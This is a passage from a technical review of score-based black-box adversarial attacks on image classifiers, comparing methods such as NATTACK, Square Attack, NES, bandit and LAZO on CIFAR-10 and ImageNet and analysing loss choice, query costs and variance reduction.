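| Undefended Wide ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 99.3% | 96.8% | 100% |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 16.9% | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 96.1% | 68.4% | 97.7% |
| Adversarial training with a generative network | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 76.4% | 53.7% | 98.3% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 92.9% | 95.7% | 100% |
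| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.0% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.0% | 42.3% | 91.2% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 5.9% | 96.2% | 100% |
| Undefended Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 0.031 | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Randomised inputs | ImageNet | 0.031 | 6.7% | 45.9% | 96.5% |
| Input transformation | ImageNet | 0.05 ($\ell_2$) | 38.3% | 66.5% | 100% |

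NATTACK matches or beats the others in every row, although Li and colleagues adjusted its step size and number of samples for images on which the default settings failed. They also tuned the main parameters of the competing methods.

ZOO's zeros are probably due to its very small nudges. Thermometer encoding sorts each pixel value into one of a few levels, so a change of 0.0001 usually leaves the network's input unchanged and the estimated slope is zero. Stochastic activation pruning and randomised inputs make the scores vary between queries, and dividing that variation by a tiny nudge would produce an error much larger than the slope.

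A year later, Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that Square Attack needed 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries on average than SignHunter in untargeted attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Both methods use only the sign of each change in loss, so the advantage must come from differences in the perturbations they try and in their starting points.

### BlackboxBench and the diffusion tests

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because the networks, limits and code all differ. BlackboxBench implements 29 query-based attacks and 30 transfer attacks in one code base and runs them on CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet. Each score-based attack goes through the same four stages: choosing a starting image, querying the classifier, generating a perturbation and checking whether to accept it. Zheng and colleagues report 14,950 evaluations in all, each covering one attack on one network under one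 setting.

The strongest score-based method in BlackboxBench was MCG, the meta-learning attack of Yin and colleagues. It belongs to a group of methods that use a substitute network as well as the scores, and Zheng and colleagues found that this group needed fewer queries and smaller perturbations. A substitute network provides promising directions before the attacker makes any queries. The ranking therefore favors methods with information from outside the scores, which the six methods described above lack.

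Zheng and colleagues, whose collection of attacks spans 2017 to 2023, found that two newer architectures, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, resisted query-based attacks better than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. They attribute this to smoother decision boundaries.

In a more recent comparison, *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues (a different team from the one behind ZOO) moved six older attacks from pixel space to the latent space of Stable Diffusion 2.0. This diffusion model generates an image by removing noise step by step from a latent, a compressed version of the image. They ran the original image backwards through the last five of 20 steps to get a noisy latent, then denoised it. The attacker could alter the latent before the first of these denoising steps and after each one, giving six opportunities per image.

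Each opportunity allowed 60 or 120 queries, for a maximum of 360 or 720 per image. No latent value could move by more than 0.1 at a time, but there was no limit on how much the pixels of the final image could change. The tests were untargeted and covered 1,000 ImageNet images and eleven classifiers. All six methods used the same loss, based on the log-probability of the strongest rival class. The table gives the average accuracy of the eleven classifiers after each attack, so lower figures mean stronger attacks. Accuracy on the unaltered images was 89.4%.

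| Method | Uses | At most 360 queries | At most 720 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZOsignSGD | Size, forward differences | 21.3% | 12.1% |
| SignHunter | Sign | 22.5% | 14.3% |
| NES | Size, antithetic pairs | 24.2% | 12.6% |
| Bandits | Size, with a running gradient estimate | 26.6% | 16.7% |
| Square Attack | Sign | 37.7% | 24.1% |
| SimBA | Sign | 79.6% | 70.8% |

ZOsignSGD is NES with forward differences instead of pairs. Bandits carries its gradient estimate from one step to the next. When Chen and colleagues repeated the ZOsignSGD tests with three random seeds, the average accuracy varied by 0.2 to 0.3 points, so the half-point gap between ZOsignSGD and NES at the larger budget is only weak evidence that the methods differ.

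The methods' ranking doesn't follow what information they use from the loss. SignHunter does about as well as the methods that use the size of changes in the loss, while SimBA fails on most images. Chen and colleagues point out that the four best methods change every latent value in every probe. SimBA changes one value at a time, so with 60 queries it can alter at most 60 of them. Square Attack changes a square patch because convolutional filters are sensitive to blocks of pixels, a reason that may not apply to a latent.

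Knowing the scores still helped. On ResNet-50, a label-only attack adapted to the same diffusion model left accuracy at 37.9% after 360 queries, while ZOsignSGD left it at 20.8%. The label-only attack did no better even with 7,200 queries.

### The extra cost of a targeted attack

The NES median is for targeted attacks, while the Square Attack and diffusion results above are for untargeted ones. We can't compare these figures to measure how much harder targeted attacks are, because the limits, networks and methods also differ.

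The ZOO tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 come closer to a matched comparison, since they used the same networks, optimiser and stopping rule for both goals. Targeted attacks took 17% longer on MNIST and 15% longer on CIFAR-10, and their perturbations were 33% and 100% larger, respectively. The times are in minutes instead of queries and include the search for a smaller perturbation after the first success, so they may understate how much longer a targeted attack takes to first succeed. The match is also inexact because the untargeted tests used 200 images, while the targeted tests used 100 images with nine targets each.

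The bagel image shows why a targeted attack on ImageNet can need many more queries than an untargeted one. Inception-v3 gave the bagel a probability of 97.0%, a guillotine 1.15% and the target, a grand piano, 0.0006%. The log-probability margin was therefore about 4.4 for an untargeted attack and 12.0 for the targeted one. If both losses were linear and equally steep, closing the larger gap with a perturbation of the same $\ell_2$ length would require the cosine between the perturbation and the gradient to be 2.7 times as high. This cosine grows with the square root of the number of queries, so the targeted attack would need about seven times as many.

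Real losses can differ in steepness, and the easiest class to reach isn't always the wrong class with the highest initial score. ZOO's *untargeted* attack failed on this same image when it could search only 32×32 patterns, but the targeted attack succeeded after it moved to larger ones. The choice of search space can therefore matter more than whether the attack is targeted.

Whether an attack is targeted or untargeted can also affect how methods compare. Andriushchenko and colleagues say Square Attack outperforms earlier methods most clearly in untargeted attacks, so a ranking from untargeted tests may not hold for targeted ones.

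### Why these rankings don't identify the best loss

The losses can't explain how NATTACK, ZOO and NES compare against thermometer encoding, although the size of the probes might. NATTACK and ZOO both lower the log-probability margin, which ZOO combines with a distance term, but NATTACK succeeded every time and ZOO never did. NES, which Li and colleagues describe as lowering the raw probability of the original class, succeeded on 96.5% of the same images.

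Li and colleagues also added parts of NATTACK to NES one at a time. Against thermometer encoding with adversarial training, NES alone had a success rate of 42.3%. Clipping each probe before scoring it raised the rate to 54.7%, adding the hyperbolic tangent mapping raised it to 83.3%, and z-scoring the losses raised it to 90.9%, compared with 91.2% for the full NATTACK. Against stochastic activation pruning, the same changes raised the rate from 96.2% to 100%. None of these changes replaces the loss, though z-scoring changes how the attack uses it. If the modified NES kept its original loss, switching to the margin could have added at most a fraction of a point on these two classifiers. The loss may still matter elsewhere, since a success rate near 100% leaves little room for improvement.

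Square Attack was more efficient than SignHunter on pixels, but on diffusion latents SignHunter left the classifier with far lower accuracy. The tests also used different budgets and losses, so the reversal has several possible causes.

The diffusion comparison uses the same loss for all six methods, so it can help compare search rules but can't show which loss is best. Even the effects of the search rules are hard to separate from those of their settings, which Chen and colleagues took from BlackboxBench, where the attacks work on pixels. They varied some of the general settings for ZOsignSGD on ResNet-50 and ViT-B. With the loss and number of queries unchanged, raising the limit on each change to the latent from 0.02 to 0.1 cut the average accuracy from 78.9% to 22.4%. That difference of 56.5 points is nearly as large as the 58.3 points between the best and worst methods in their comparison.

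## Experiments that compare one loss with another

To isolate the effect of a loss, an experiment has to run the same attack on the same images with two different losses. Most attack papers give a reason for their choice of loss but don't run this comparison. Uesato and colleagues, for example, chose the logit margin for their SPSA attack because, they said, it is easier to optimise than cross-entropy, and they cited Carlini and Wagner. But Carlini and Wagner had compared losses in targeted attacks with exact gradients, so their experiment didn't test the choice for SPSA, which was untargeted and estimated its gradients from scores. The choice may still be right, since untargeted cross-entropy is nearly flat on a confidently classified image.

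### Why Square Attack changes its loss with its goal

The appendix to the Square Attack paper comes closest to a score-only comparison. Andriushchenko and colleagues use the margin loss for untargeted attacks. They also tried its targeted form, but found that it used queries inefficiently and switched to cross-entropy on the target class. Their cross-entropy formula exponentiates the scores, so the scores are logits and the targeted loss they dropped was the logit margin.

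They give no query counts for the targeted margin, so the size of the improvement is unknown. They did measure the effect of most other parts of the attack. For the version that limits the largest pixel change, they tested nine alternatives to their chosen combination of shapes, signs and starting patterns, each on 1,000 images. Over ten random seeds, an untargeted attack on ResNet-50 took 72 queries on average, with a standard deviation of 2, so a test of the two losses with the same precision could have detected a difference of 10%.

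They hypothesize that the inefficiency arises because the strongest rival class keeps changing, so the changes that the search accepts tend to cancel each other. They say they saw this effect particularly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but they don't report how often the strongest rival changed or how often a later square undid an earlier one.

### How a changing rival could waste queries

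Square Attack accepts a change only if it lowers the loss, so it can't return to an earlier image, whose loss would be higher. But accepted changes can still partly cancel each other out. In this example, either of two other classes can have the highest logit, while the target's logit stays at 0.

| | Rival A | Rival B | Targeted logit margin | Targeted cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.47 |
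| After the first change | 6.5 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 8.04 |
| After the second change | 7.7 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 8.10 |

A search on the margin accepts both changes, while a search on cross-entropy accepts only the first. The second change lowers the margin by only 0.1 and raises rival A's score by 1.2, after the first had lowered that score by 1.5.

The margin can also waste queries without any cancellation, because it rejects proposals that would have helped. To see how often, it helps to write cross-entropy in a form that resembles the margin. From the softmax formula,

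$$\log \frac{p_y}{1 - p_y} = z_y - \log \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k}$$

The left side rises whenever $p_y$ does. An accept-or-reject search on $\log p_y$ therefore makes the same decisions as a search on the right side, which is the untargeted logit margin with a soft maximum in place of the hard one. The same is true in a targeted attack, with $t$ in place of $y$ and the signs reversed. If the scores are exact, the flatness of untargeted cross-entropy doesn't matter for this kind of search, and the two losses differ only in how they treat the rival classes.

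Suppose that $m$ rivals are tied as the strongest and the others are far behind. A proposal changes each logit by a small random amount, drawn independently from the same symmetric distribution.

- The targeted margin falls only if the target gains on every tied rival. Any of the $m + 1$ changes is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is $1/(m+1)$.
- The untargeted margin falls if at least one tied rival gains on the original class, which has a probability of $m/(m+1)$.
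- Cross-entropy compares the target or the original class with the average of the tied rivals, so it falls about half the time for either goal.

| Tied rivals | Targeted margin falls | Untargeted margin falls | Cross-entropy falls, either goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 50% |

The table shows why one loss might suit one goal and not the other, although real logits don't change independently, exact ties are rare, and the table omits the size of each fall. A targeted attacker needs the target class to score higher than every other class, whereas an untargeted attacker needs only one other class to score higher than the original. This is consistent with the loss Andriushchenko and colleagues chose for each goal and with their remark about ImageNet.

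If cancellation is the main problem, later accepted squares should often reverse earlier ones. If rejection is the main problem, the share of accepted proposals should fall as more rival classes have scores close to the highest. An attacker could record reversals and the acceptance rate without extra queries, because the scores already show which rival is strongest.

Either problem would appear mainly after the start of the attack. At the start, the original class of a confidently classified image scores far above every other class, and the targeted margin and cross-entropy have almost the same gradient. This phase may be short, since Square Attack's untargeted version needed a median of 24 queries to change the label on Inception-v3. The targeted version needed a median of 2,859. If the original class loses its lead about as quickly in both, a targeted attack uses most of its queries after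 that, when several other classes have scores close to the highest.

### Square Attack's targeted results

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the cross-entropy version on Inception-v3 with a random target class for each image. The table lists those results beside the untargeted ones for the same network and limits. The query counts include only successful attacks.

| Limit | Goal and loss | Images | Query budget | Failures | Average queries | Median queries |
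|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change 0.05 | Untargeted, margin | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 |
| Largest change 0.05 | Targeted, cross-entropy | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0.0% | 4,584 | 2,859 |
| Euclidean distance 5 | Untargeted, margin | 1,000 | 10,000 | 7.1% | 1,100 | 385 |
| Euclidean distance 5 | Targeted, cross-entropy | 200 | 60,000 | 33.5% | 19,794 | 15,946 |

Under the largest-change limit, the targeted attack took about 23 times as many queries on average as the untargeted attack. The goal, the loss, the query budget and the initial size of the squares all differed between the two attacks, so the increase can't be attributed to cross-entropy, or solely to having a target. The first squares covered 1% of the image in the targeted attack and 5% in the untargeted one, so on a 299×299 image their sides started at 30 pixels instead of 67.

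No other method in the targeted comparison averaged as few as 4,584 queries. The nearest, an evolution strategy, averaged 6,662 with no failures. The comparison with SignHunter, which averaged 8,814, is more useful because Andriushchenko and colleagues ran SignHunter themselves with cross-entropy. Since the loss was the same, the difference has to come from the search, although they tested SignHunter on only 100 images.

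Under the Euclidean limit, Square Attack failed on 67 of the 200 images, compared with 49 for Bandits and 51 for SimBA. Its average query count was the lowest of the three, but that average covers fewer images and probably leaves out some of the hardest. Square Attack used cross-entropy under both limits, so the loss alone can't explain why it failed on a third of the images under the Euclidean limit and on none under the other. The appendix has no Euclidean run with the margin loss, so it is unknown whether that loss would have done better.

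### The surrogate-ensemble comparison

Cai and colleagues ran one attack with both losses, but they varied a different loss from the one computed from the target classifier's scores. Their attack uses 20 substitute networks, whose weights the attacker has.

1. Give every substitute network the same weight in a combined loss.
2. Lower the combined loss with ten steps of projected gradient descent, using exact gradients from the substitutes.
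3. Submit the resulting image to the classifier under attack, and stop if it succeeds.
4. Otherwise pick one substitute, try a slightly higher and a slightly lower weight for it, and build a new image for each.
5. Submit both images, keep the weights that gave the lower loss on the classifier under attack, and return to step 4 with another substitute.

The attack therefore uses the scores to search over 20 weights instead of thousands of pixel values. Cai and colleagues varied the loss in step 2, where each substitute network contributed either a margin or a cross-entropy. They ran targeted attacks on VGG-19 with 100 images, changing no pixel value by more than 16/255. The two losses performed similarly in a graph of success against queries, but the paper doesn't state the numbers.

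This leaves little room to test score-based losses. When the full attack was run on VGG-19 with equal weights, 54% of the attacks succeeded on the first query, before any score had influenced the search, and 96% had succeeded after 50 queries. Also, with only 100 images, the sampling error is about five percentage points for a success rate near 54%, so a modest difference between the losses could have gone unnoticed.

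The similarity agrees with the algebra for the start of a targeted attack. The losses should differ more once the attacker has fooled some of the substitutes. With cross-entropy, a substitute's influence on the gradient shrinks as the target becomes more likely, whereas with the margin it stays constant until the target leads by $\kappa$ and then drops to zero. In this attack, any effect of that difference on the final success rate was too small to notice.

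Cai and colleagues also tested three ways of combining the 20 networks: averaging their probabilities and taking one cross-entropy, averaging their logits and computing one loss, and computing a loss for each network and averaging the losses. Averaging the losses did as well as the other two or better, contrary to some earlier claims in favour of averaging logits. This experiment, too, tested how to use exact gradients from several models.

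### Older comparisons with exact gradients

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses using the same optimisation method for each, which isolated the effect of the loss. Cross-entropy matched the logit margin's success rate but needed larger perturbations. Most score-only attacks fix the maximum perturbation size in advance, so it isn't clear that the logit margin would also need fewer queries.

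In 2020 Croce and Hein compared cross-entropy with their difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which doesn't change when the logits are rescaled. They kept both in AutoAttack, which runs the same gradient method with each, so a model that withstands the attack with one loss may still fail against it with the other.

A score-only attacker who uses the logit margin has less to gain from the ratio. If the scores are exact, rescaling the logits does not change the decisions of an accept-or-reject search on the margin, the order in which a rank-based method puts the probes, or the signs of an estimated gradient. The ratio's slope also jumps when the second and third classes swap places or when the third and fourth do, so an attacker with a finite smoothing radius faces more kinks in the loss between probes.

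Both comparisons used exact gradients, which capture even a slight slope in the loss. They therefore show the shape of a loss, but not how many queries an attacker would need to estimate its slope from scores. A loss could rank well with exact gradients and poorly with noisy estimates if the highest-scoring competing class changes between queries, or if the differences in loss are close to the precision of the scores.

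### Aiming at the current strongest rival

Instead of lowering the score of the original class, an untargeted attacker can raise the score of a wrong class, and can choose that class again at every query. Chen and colleagues do this in their 2026 attack on diffusion latents. They look up the highest-scoring class other than the original one and try to increase its log-probability. As a loss to minimise, this is

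$$L = -\max_{k \neq y} \log p_k = -\log p_r$$

Their rule has a separate case for images that the classifier already gets wrong, in which the attacker raises the predicted class's score. The choice is the same, because the predicted class is then the highest-scoring wrong class.

Although the chosen class can change, the loss doesn't shift from one probe to the next. It is a single fixed function of the image, equal to the lowest of the targeted cross-entropies for all the wrong classes. Adding and subtracting $\log p_y$ shows how it is related to the logit margin:

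$$-\log p_r = (\log p_y - \log p_r) - \log p_y = (z_y - z_r) - \log p_y$$

The last term is close to zero while the classifier is confident. With the earlier logits of 8, 3 and 1, the loss is 5.0076 and the margin is 5. Like the logit margin, the rule therefore avoids the flat start of untargeted cross-entropy. When several rivals are tied, it also shares the untargeted margin's advantage that only one of them has to rise.

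The margin loss and cross-entropy differ more as the original class's probability falls. At the decision boundary the margin is always 0, but cross-entropy can be anywhere from 0.69, when two classes share all the probability equally, to 6.9, when 1,000 classes do. An attacker using cross-entropy therefore has to check the predicted label to know whether the attack has succeeded.

The loss can also fall after a step in the wrong direction. Suppose a step raises the probability of the original class from 0.50 to 0.56 and that of the strongest rival from 0.30 to 0.33, with both gains coming from weaker classes. The loss falls from 1.20 to 1.11, but the logit margin rises from 0.51 to 0.53. This can happen only when the weaker classes have enough probability to lose, so it should be uncommon early in an attack.

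Chen and colleagues used this loss with all six of their search methods and didn't compare it with the margin or with a fixed target class. Their ablation keeps the loss the same and tests a related use of the strongest rival, which they call adaptive-target guidance. One extra query before each denoising step identifies the rival, and the attack then steers the diffusion model towards images of that class.

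| What the attacker changes | ResNet-50 accuracy | ViT-B accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Latent only | 20.8% | 24.0% |
| Guidance towards the strongest rival only | 85.2% | 88.8% |
| Latent and guidance towards the rival | 14.2% | 17.3% |
| Latent and a searched prompt | 13.9% | 18.7% |

These runs used ZOsignSGD, with 60 queries each time it could alter the latent. Guidance towards the rival had little effect alone, but adding it to the latent attack lowered accuracy by about another 6.6 points. Across all six search methods, the guidance lowered average accuracy by 4.1 to 8.0 points at the weaker of two settings and by 5.6 to 15.3 points at the stronger, but it also made the images less natural by a standard measure of image quality.

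The last row of the table makes it harder to attribute the gain to the choice of class. In that run, the attacker uses the scores to search for a small change to the original prompt and never names a rival class, yet the results are about as good. This run needs up to 665 queries per image instead of 365. The ablation also has no run that steers towards a random wrong class or towards the class that was the strongest rival at the start, so some of the gain could come from steering away from the original class in any direction.

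### Which loss suits which goal

For untargeted attacks, the logit margin is the better-supported choice, mostly because its slope is constant, which matters when an attack estimates gradients or receives rounded scores. Square Attack and SPSA both use a margin, and the loss in the diffusion attack is almost the same as the margin at the start. These are design choices, so the attacks' success doesn't show that another loss would have done worse. The case for the margin is weakest for accept-or-reject searches with exact scores, where cross-entropy amounts to a margin with a soft maximum. The calculation with tied rivals favours the hard maximum there, but only under its simplified assumptions.

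Andriushchenko and colleagues tried both losses for targeted attacks with a score-only method and preferred cross-entropy, which gives it some direct support. Cross-entropy is therefore a reasonable starting point for a random search over many classes, but without their query counts, we can't estimate how many queries it would save. The surrogate-ensemble result gives no reason to expect a large difference between the losses when the attacker has gradients.

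The advantage is less certain for NES and similar methods, because averaging over probes already softens the maximum. If two rivals are tied and the random steps are equally likely to put either ahead, each leads in about half the probes, so the average estimate gives each a weight of about one half, as cross-entropy does. This works only if the smoothing radius is large enough for the probes to change which rival leads. If the radius is very small and one rival is slightly ahead, nearly every probe measures the slope for that rival alone, and the next step can push the other into the lead.

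## Experiments on reducing variance when attacking one image

Once the attacker has subtracted a good baseline, most of the remaining error comes from testing only a few directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. With $n$ random directions and $d$ input values, the cosine between the estimated and true gradients is only about $\sqrt{n/d}$. The attacker can raise this cosine by using more probes, keeping information from earlier steps, or choosing better directions. Most of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2022 and used classifiers that are now old, so their query counts are mainly of historical interest.

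### More probes per step

Averaging $n$ independent probes divides the variance by $n$. *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) proves a bound of this form for antithetic pairs. Its convergence guarantee sets the number of directions per step to $d$ times the number of steps, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions. For 100 steps on a 299×299 colour image, this is about 26.8 million directions per step.

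The experiments used 25 directions, a number picked from a range of 5 to 50. It was the same for MNIST, which has 784 input values, and ImageNet, which has 268,203. If the attack had needed equally accurate estimates on both, ImageNet would have required about 340 times as many directions as MNIST.

A small batch makes sense if the attacker moves every pixel by a fixed amount. For a linear loss, the progress per step grows with $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of directions, so doubling $n$ increases that progress by 41% but doubles the number of queries. However, the limit on the perturbation favors larger batches. With a step of 0.01 and a limit of 0.05, a pixel value that moves in the same direction five times reaches the limit. A noisy attack therefore reaches the limit with some pixels moved in the wrong direction, and later steps have to undo those changes.

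Sharma and colleagues tried dividing the queries between two kinds of measurement. They estimate the gradient from $n_r$ random directions, use that estimate to choose about $n_c$ individual pixel values to measure, and average the two results. Pixels with larger estimated slopes have a higher chance of selection. If every pixel had the same chance, their formula would give the random-direction estimate a weight of

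$$\frac{1}{1 + n_c/d + n_c/n_r}$$

When $n_c$ is much smaller than $d$, this weight is the share of measurements that used random directions, so measuring a pixel helps no more than measuring a random direction. Any gain has to come from choosing informative pixels. With 50 directions on a 32×32 colour image, the noise in each component of the first estimate is about eight times a typical component of the gradient, so the choice would be close to random unless a few pixels dominated the gradient. Sharma and colleagues nevertheless report that combining the two kinds of estimate gives a better balance of queries and success than using either alone.

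### Momentum

Momentum averages over time instead of within a step. The attacker keeps a running average $m_t$ and adds a little of each new estimate $\hat g_t$:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1 - \beta)\, \hat g_t$$

If the gradient never changed, the variance of $m_t$ would settle at $(1-\beta)/(1+\beta)$ times that of a single estimate, a reduction by a factor of 19 for $\beta = 0.9$ and 199 for $\beta = 0.99$, without extra queries. But the gradient changes as the image moves, so the average lags behind it and is biased. For exact gradients, Chen and colleagues bound the lag by a quantity proportional to $1/(1-\beta)$. Increasing $\beta$ from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore reduces the variance about tenfold but raises the bound on the lag tenfold.

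Their attack uses $m_t$ in a Frank–Wolfe step, which moves the image part of the way towards a corner of the permitted region:

$$x^{(t+1)} = (1 - \gamma_t)\, x^{(t)} + \gamma_t \left(x_0 - \varepsilon\, \mathrm{sign}(m_t)\right)$$

The result always lies between two permitted images, so it needs no projection to satisfy the limit on the perturbation. The fraction $\gamma_t$ was $0.8/\sqrt{t}$. Chen and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 1,000 MNIST images and 250 ImageNet images, with at most 50,000 queries each. The averages below include failed runs.

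| Method | MNIST success | MNIST average queries | ImageNet success | ImageNet average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 96.8% | 5,349 | 88.0% | 26,303 |
| Bandits | 86.1% | 8,689 | 72.0% | 27,173 |
| Frank–Wolfe with momentum | 99.9% | 1,144 | 98.4% | 15,099 |

The gain over NES is large, but it can't be attributed to momentum because the two attacks also move the image differently, and Chen and colleagues report no score-only run without momentum. The smallest $\beta$ they tried was 0.5. Momentum can evidently also speed up an attack for reasons other than reducing variance. In their tests with exact gradients, which have no sampling noise, adding momentum to projected gradient descent cut the average number of iterations on ImageNet from 8.7 to 5.0.

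Their convergence bound doesn't explain the gain either, since it gets worse as $\beta$ rises. It contains the factor $(3-\beta)/(1-\beta)$, which is 3 without momentum and 2,001 at $\beta = 0.999$, the value they used on ImageNet.

The printed algorithm also sets the initial average equal to the first estimate, which is puzzling. A successful ImageNet attack took about 290 steps, and with $\beta = 0.999$ the first estimate would still have 75% of the weight at the end, so most of its noise would remain. If the average started at zero, all the estimates would have similar weights, and for an unchanging gradient the cosine would rise from about 0.01 to 0.16.

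*ZO-AdaMM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2019) combines momentum, $m_t$, with a separate step size for each input value. It keeps a running average of squared gradient estimates, $v_t$, and divides each component of $m_t$ by the square root of the largest $v_t$ seen so far for that component. This shrinks the steps for components whose estimates have been large. Because the maximum never falls, one unusually noisy estimate can keep a component's steps small for the rest of the attack.

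They also point out that the usual projection can stop an attack that uses sign steps from moving. Suppose the attacker wants to minimise $-2x_1 - x_2$ subject to $|x_1 + x_2| \le 1$, and starts at $(0.5, 0.5)$. A sign step raises both values equally and the projection returns them to the start, although raising $x_1$ and lowering $x_2$ would help. Measuring distance in the projection with the same scaling as the steps avoids this. The two projections are identical when the limit is on the largest pixel change, because each value is clipped separately, so the problem concerns other limits, such as Euclidean distance.

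### The bandit attack

In 2018 Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry proposed an attack that stores a gradient estimate and tries to improve it. Their "bandit" attack is named after bandit optimisation, in which a learner sees only the loss of the options it tries. *Subspace Attack* (Yan, Guo and Zhang, 2019) describes the procedure. Here $q$ is the stored estimate, and the signs are set for an attacker who minimises the loss. Each step goes as follows.

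1. Draw a random direction $u$ and form two candidate estimates, $q + \tau u$ and $q - \tau u$.
2. Scale both to length 1, giving $\bar q_+$ and $\bar q_-$, and submit the images $x + \delta \bar q_+$ and $x + \delta \bar q_-$.
3. Move $q$ towards the candidate that raised the loss more, by adding $\eta \Delta$, where

$$\Delta = \frac{L(x + \delta \bar q_+) - L(x + \delta \bar q_-)}{\tau \delta}\, u$$

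4. Move every pixel against the sign of $q$, clip the image, and repeat.

For a linear loss and a small $\tau$, the correction is approximately

$$\Delta \approx \frac{2}{|q|}\,(g_\perp \cdot u)\, u$$

where $g_\perp$ is the part of the true gradient perpendicular to $q$. The attacker therefore measures only what the stored estimate is missing. As $q$ comes into line with the gradient, both the correction and its noise shrink towards zero. With momentum, by contrast, every new estimate brings the full sampling noise.

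The attack relies on two assumptions, or priors. The time prior is that the gradient changes little between steps, so the last estimate is a good starting point for the next one. The image prior is that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, so the attacker can estimate the gradient on a coarse grid and enlarge the result.

Yan and colleagues tested the bandit attack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The attack was untargeted, with a limit of 8/255 on the largest change and at most 10,000 queries. Against a Wide ResNet, it had a median of 266 queries and failed on 1.2% of images, compared with 1,300 queries and 3.5% for NES. They left out the image prior here because it didn't help on such small pictures, so the gain comes from the time prior or from updating the image more often. The bandit attack updates the image after every two queries. The NES medians are all multiples of 100, which suggests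 that NES updated it much less often.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested the bandit attack on diffusion latents, where it did worse than both ZOsignSGD and NES. Its settings came from attacks on pixels, so this is weak evidence against the time prior itself, but it shows that the advantage doesn't automatically carry over to a new search space.

### What a wrong prior costs

If an attacker has a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is $\rho$, that direction is as accurate as an estimate from about $\rho^2 d$ random directions, since $n$ random directions give a cosine of about $\sqrt{n/d}$. A cosine of 0.05 therefore matches about 670 random directions on a 299×299 colour image but only eight on a 32×32 one. An attacker who searches only along this direction can never get a cosine above 0.05, whereas using more random directions would eventually bring the estimate as close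 to the gradient as the attacker liked.

The effect of a wrong prior depends on how the attacker uses it. If the attacker measures the slope along the prior's direction before moving, a negative $\rho$ does no harm because the measurement gives the sign, and a direction perpendicular to the gradient only wastes the queries. But an attacker who moves along a stored estimate without checking it can raise the loss.

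If the gradient suddenly reversed after a long run in one direction, the momentum average would keep pointing the wrong way for about 7 steps with $\beta = 0.9$, 69 steps with 0.99 and 693 steps with 0.999. At 50 queries per step, 693 steps would take nearly 35,000 queries. A complete reversal is unlikely, but the gradient of a margin loss does jump when the highest-scoring other class changes.

In Chen and colleagues' targeted tests on MNIST, the bandit attack averaged 2,020 queries when it succeeded and NES averaged 3,871, but the bandit attack failed on 13.9% of the images and NES on only 3.2%. Plots of success against queries show a similar pattern on ImageNet, with the bandit attack ahead on easy images and behind on hard ones. A misleading prior could produce this pattern, and Chen and colleagues conjecture that the priors are less accurate in targeted attacks.

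Poor tuning is another possible explanation. When Yan and colleagues ran the bandit attack with a targeted goal and its original update rate of $\eta = 100$, it did worse than NES on all three of their CIFAR-10 classifiers. They tried four rates on 100 separate images and chose $\eta = 1$. With that rate, its median on the Wide ResNet was 1,510 queries, against 3,600 for NES, and it never failed more often than NES. Chen and colleagues tuned the size of the image step but report no search over the update rate. They list the rate as 0.001 for MNIST and 0.0001 for ImageNet, far below 0.1, the lowest value Yan and colleagues tried. If both teams' code defines the rate the same way, some of the failures may have come from updating the prior too slowly rather than from the prior being wrong.

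### Lazy queries

Instead of an old gradient estimate, the attacker can reuse an old loss. Residual feedback always does this, subtracting the previous probe's loss from the new one. Xiao, Ling and Chen (2022), in *Lazy Queries Can Reduce Variance in Zeroth-order Optimization*, reuse it only when it looks informative. They call the method LAZO. It draws a random direction $u_t$ of length 1 and submits the probe $w_t = x_t + \sigma u_t$. It then compares the change in loss since the last probe with the distance between the two probes:

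$$D_t = \frac{|f(w_t) - f(w_{t-1})|}{|w_t - w_{t-1}|}$$

If $D_t$ is below a threshold, the attacker uses the old loss:

$$\hat g_t = \frac{d}{\sigma}\left[f(w_t) - f(w_{t-1})\right] u_t$$

Otherwise the attacker submits the opposite probe, $x_t - \sigma u_t$, to form an ordinary antithetic pair. Each step therefore uses one or two queries. This version is called LAZOa, and LAZOb reduces computation by replacing the measured distance with a constant.

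Always subtracting the old loss adds no bias, but choosing when to subtract it does, because the choice depends on the new direction. Suppose the loss at the current image is 0.05 above the old probe's loss, a step along $u$ raises it by 0.1, and a step along $-u$ lowers it by 0.1. The differences from the old loss are 0.15 and −0.05. If the attacker always reuses the old loss, the two directions contribute $0.15u$ and $0.05u$, whose average of $0.1u$ is correct. If the attacker reuses it only for differences below 0.1, they query a fresh pair for the step along $u$, which contributes $0.1u$, while the step along $-u$ still contributes $0.05u$. The average is $0.075u$, which is 25% too short.

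Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which disappears if the rule treats $u$ and $-u$ alike. Their proof assumes that the rule nearly does so. They checked the assumption by plotting accepted directions for a control problem and a resource-allocation problem, and the plots looked almost symmetric. The selection also complicates their claim of lower variance, because the rule keeps small differences. These produce small estimates, which vary less whether or not they are accurate.

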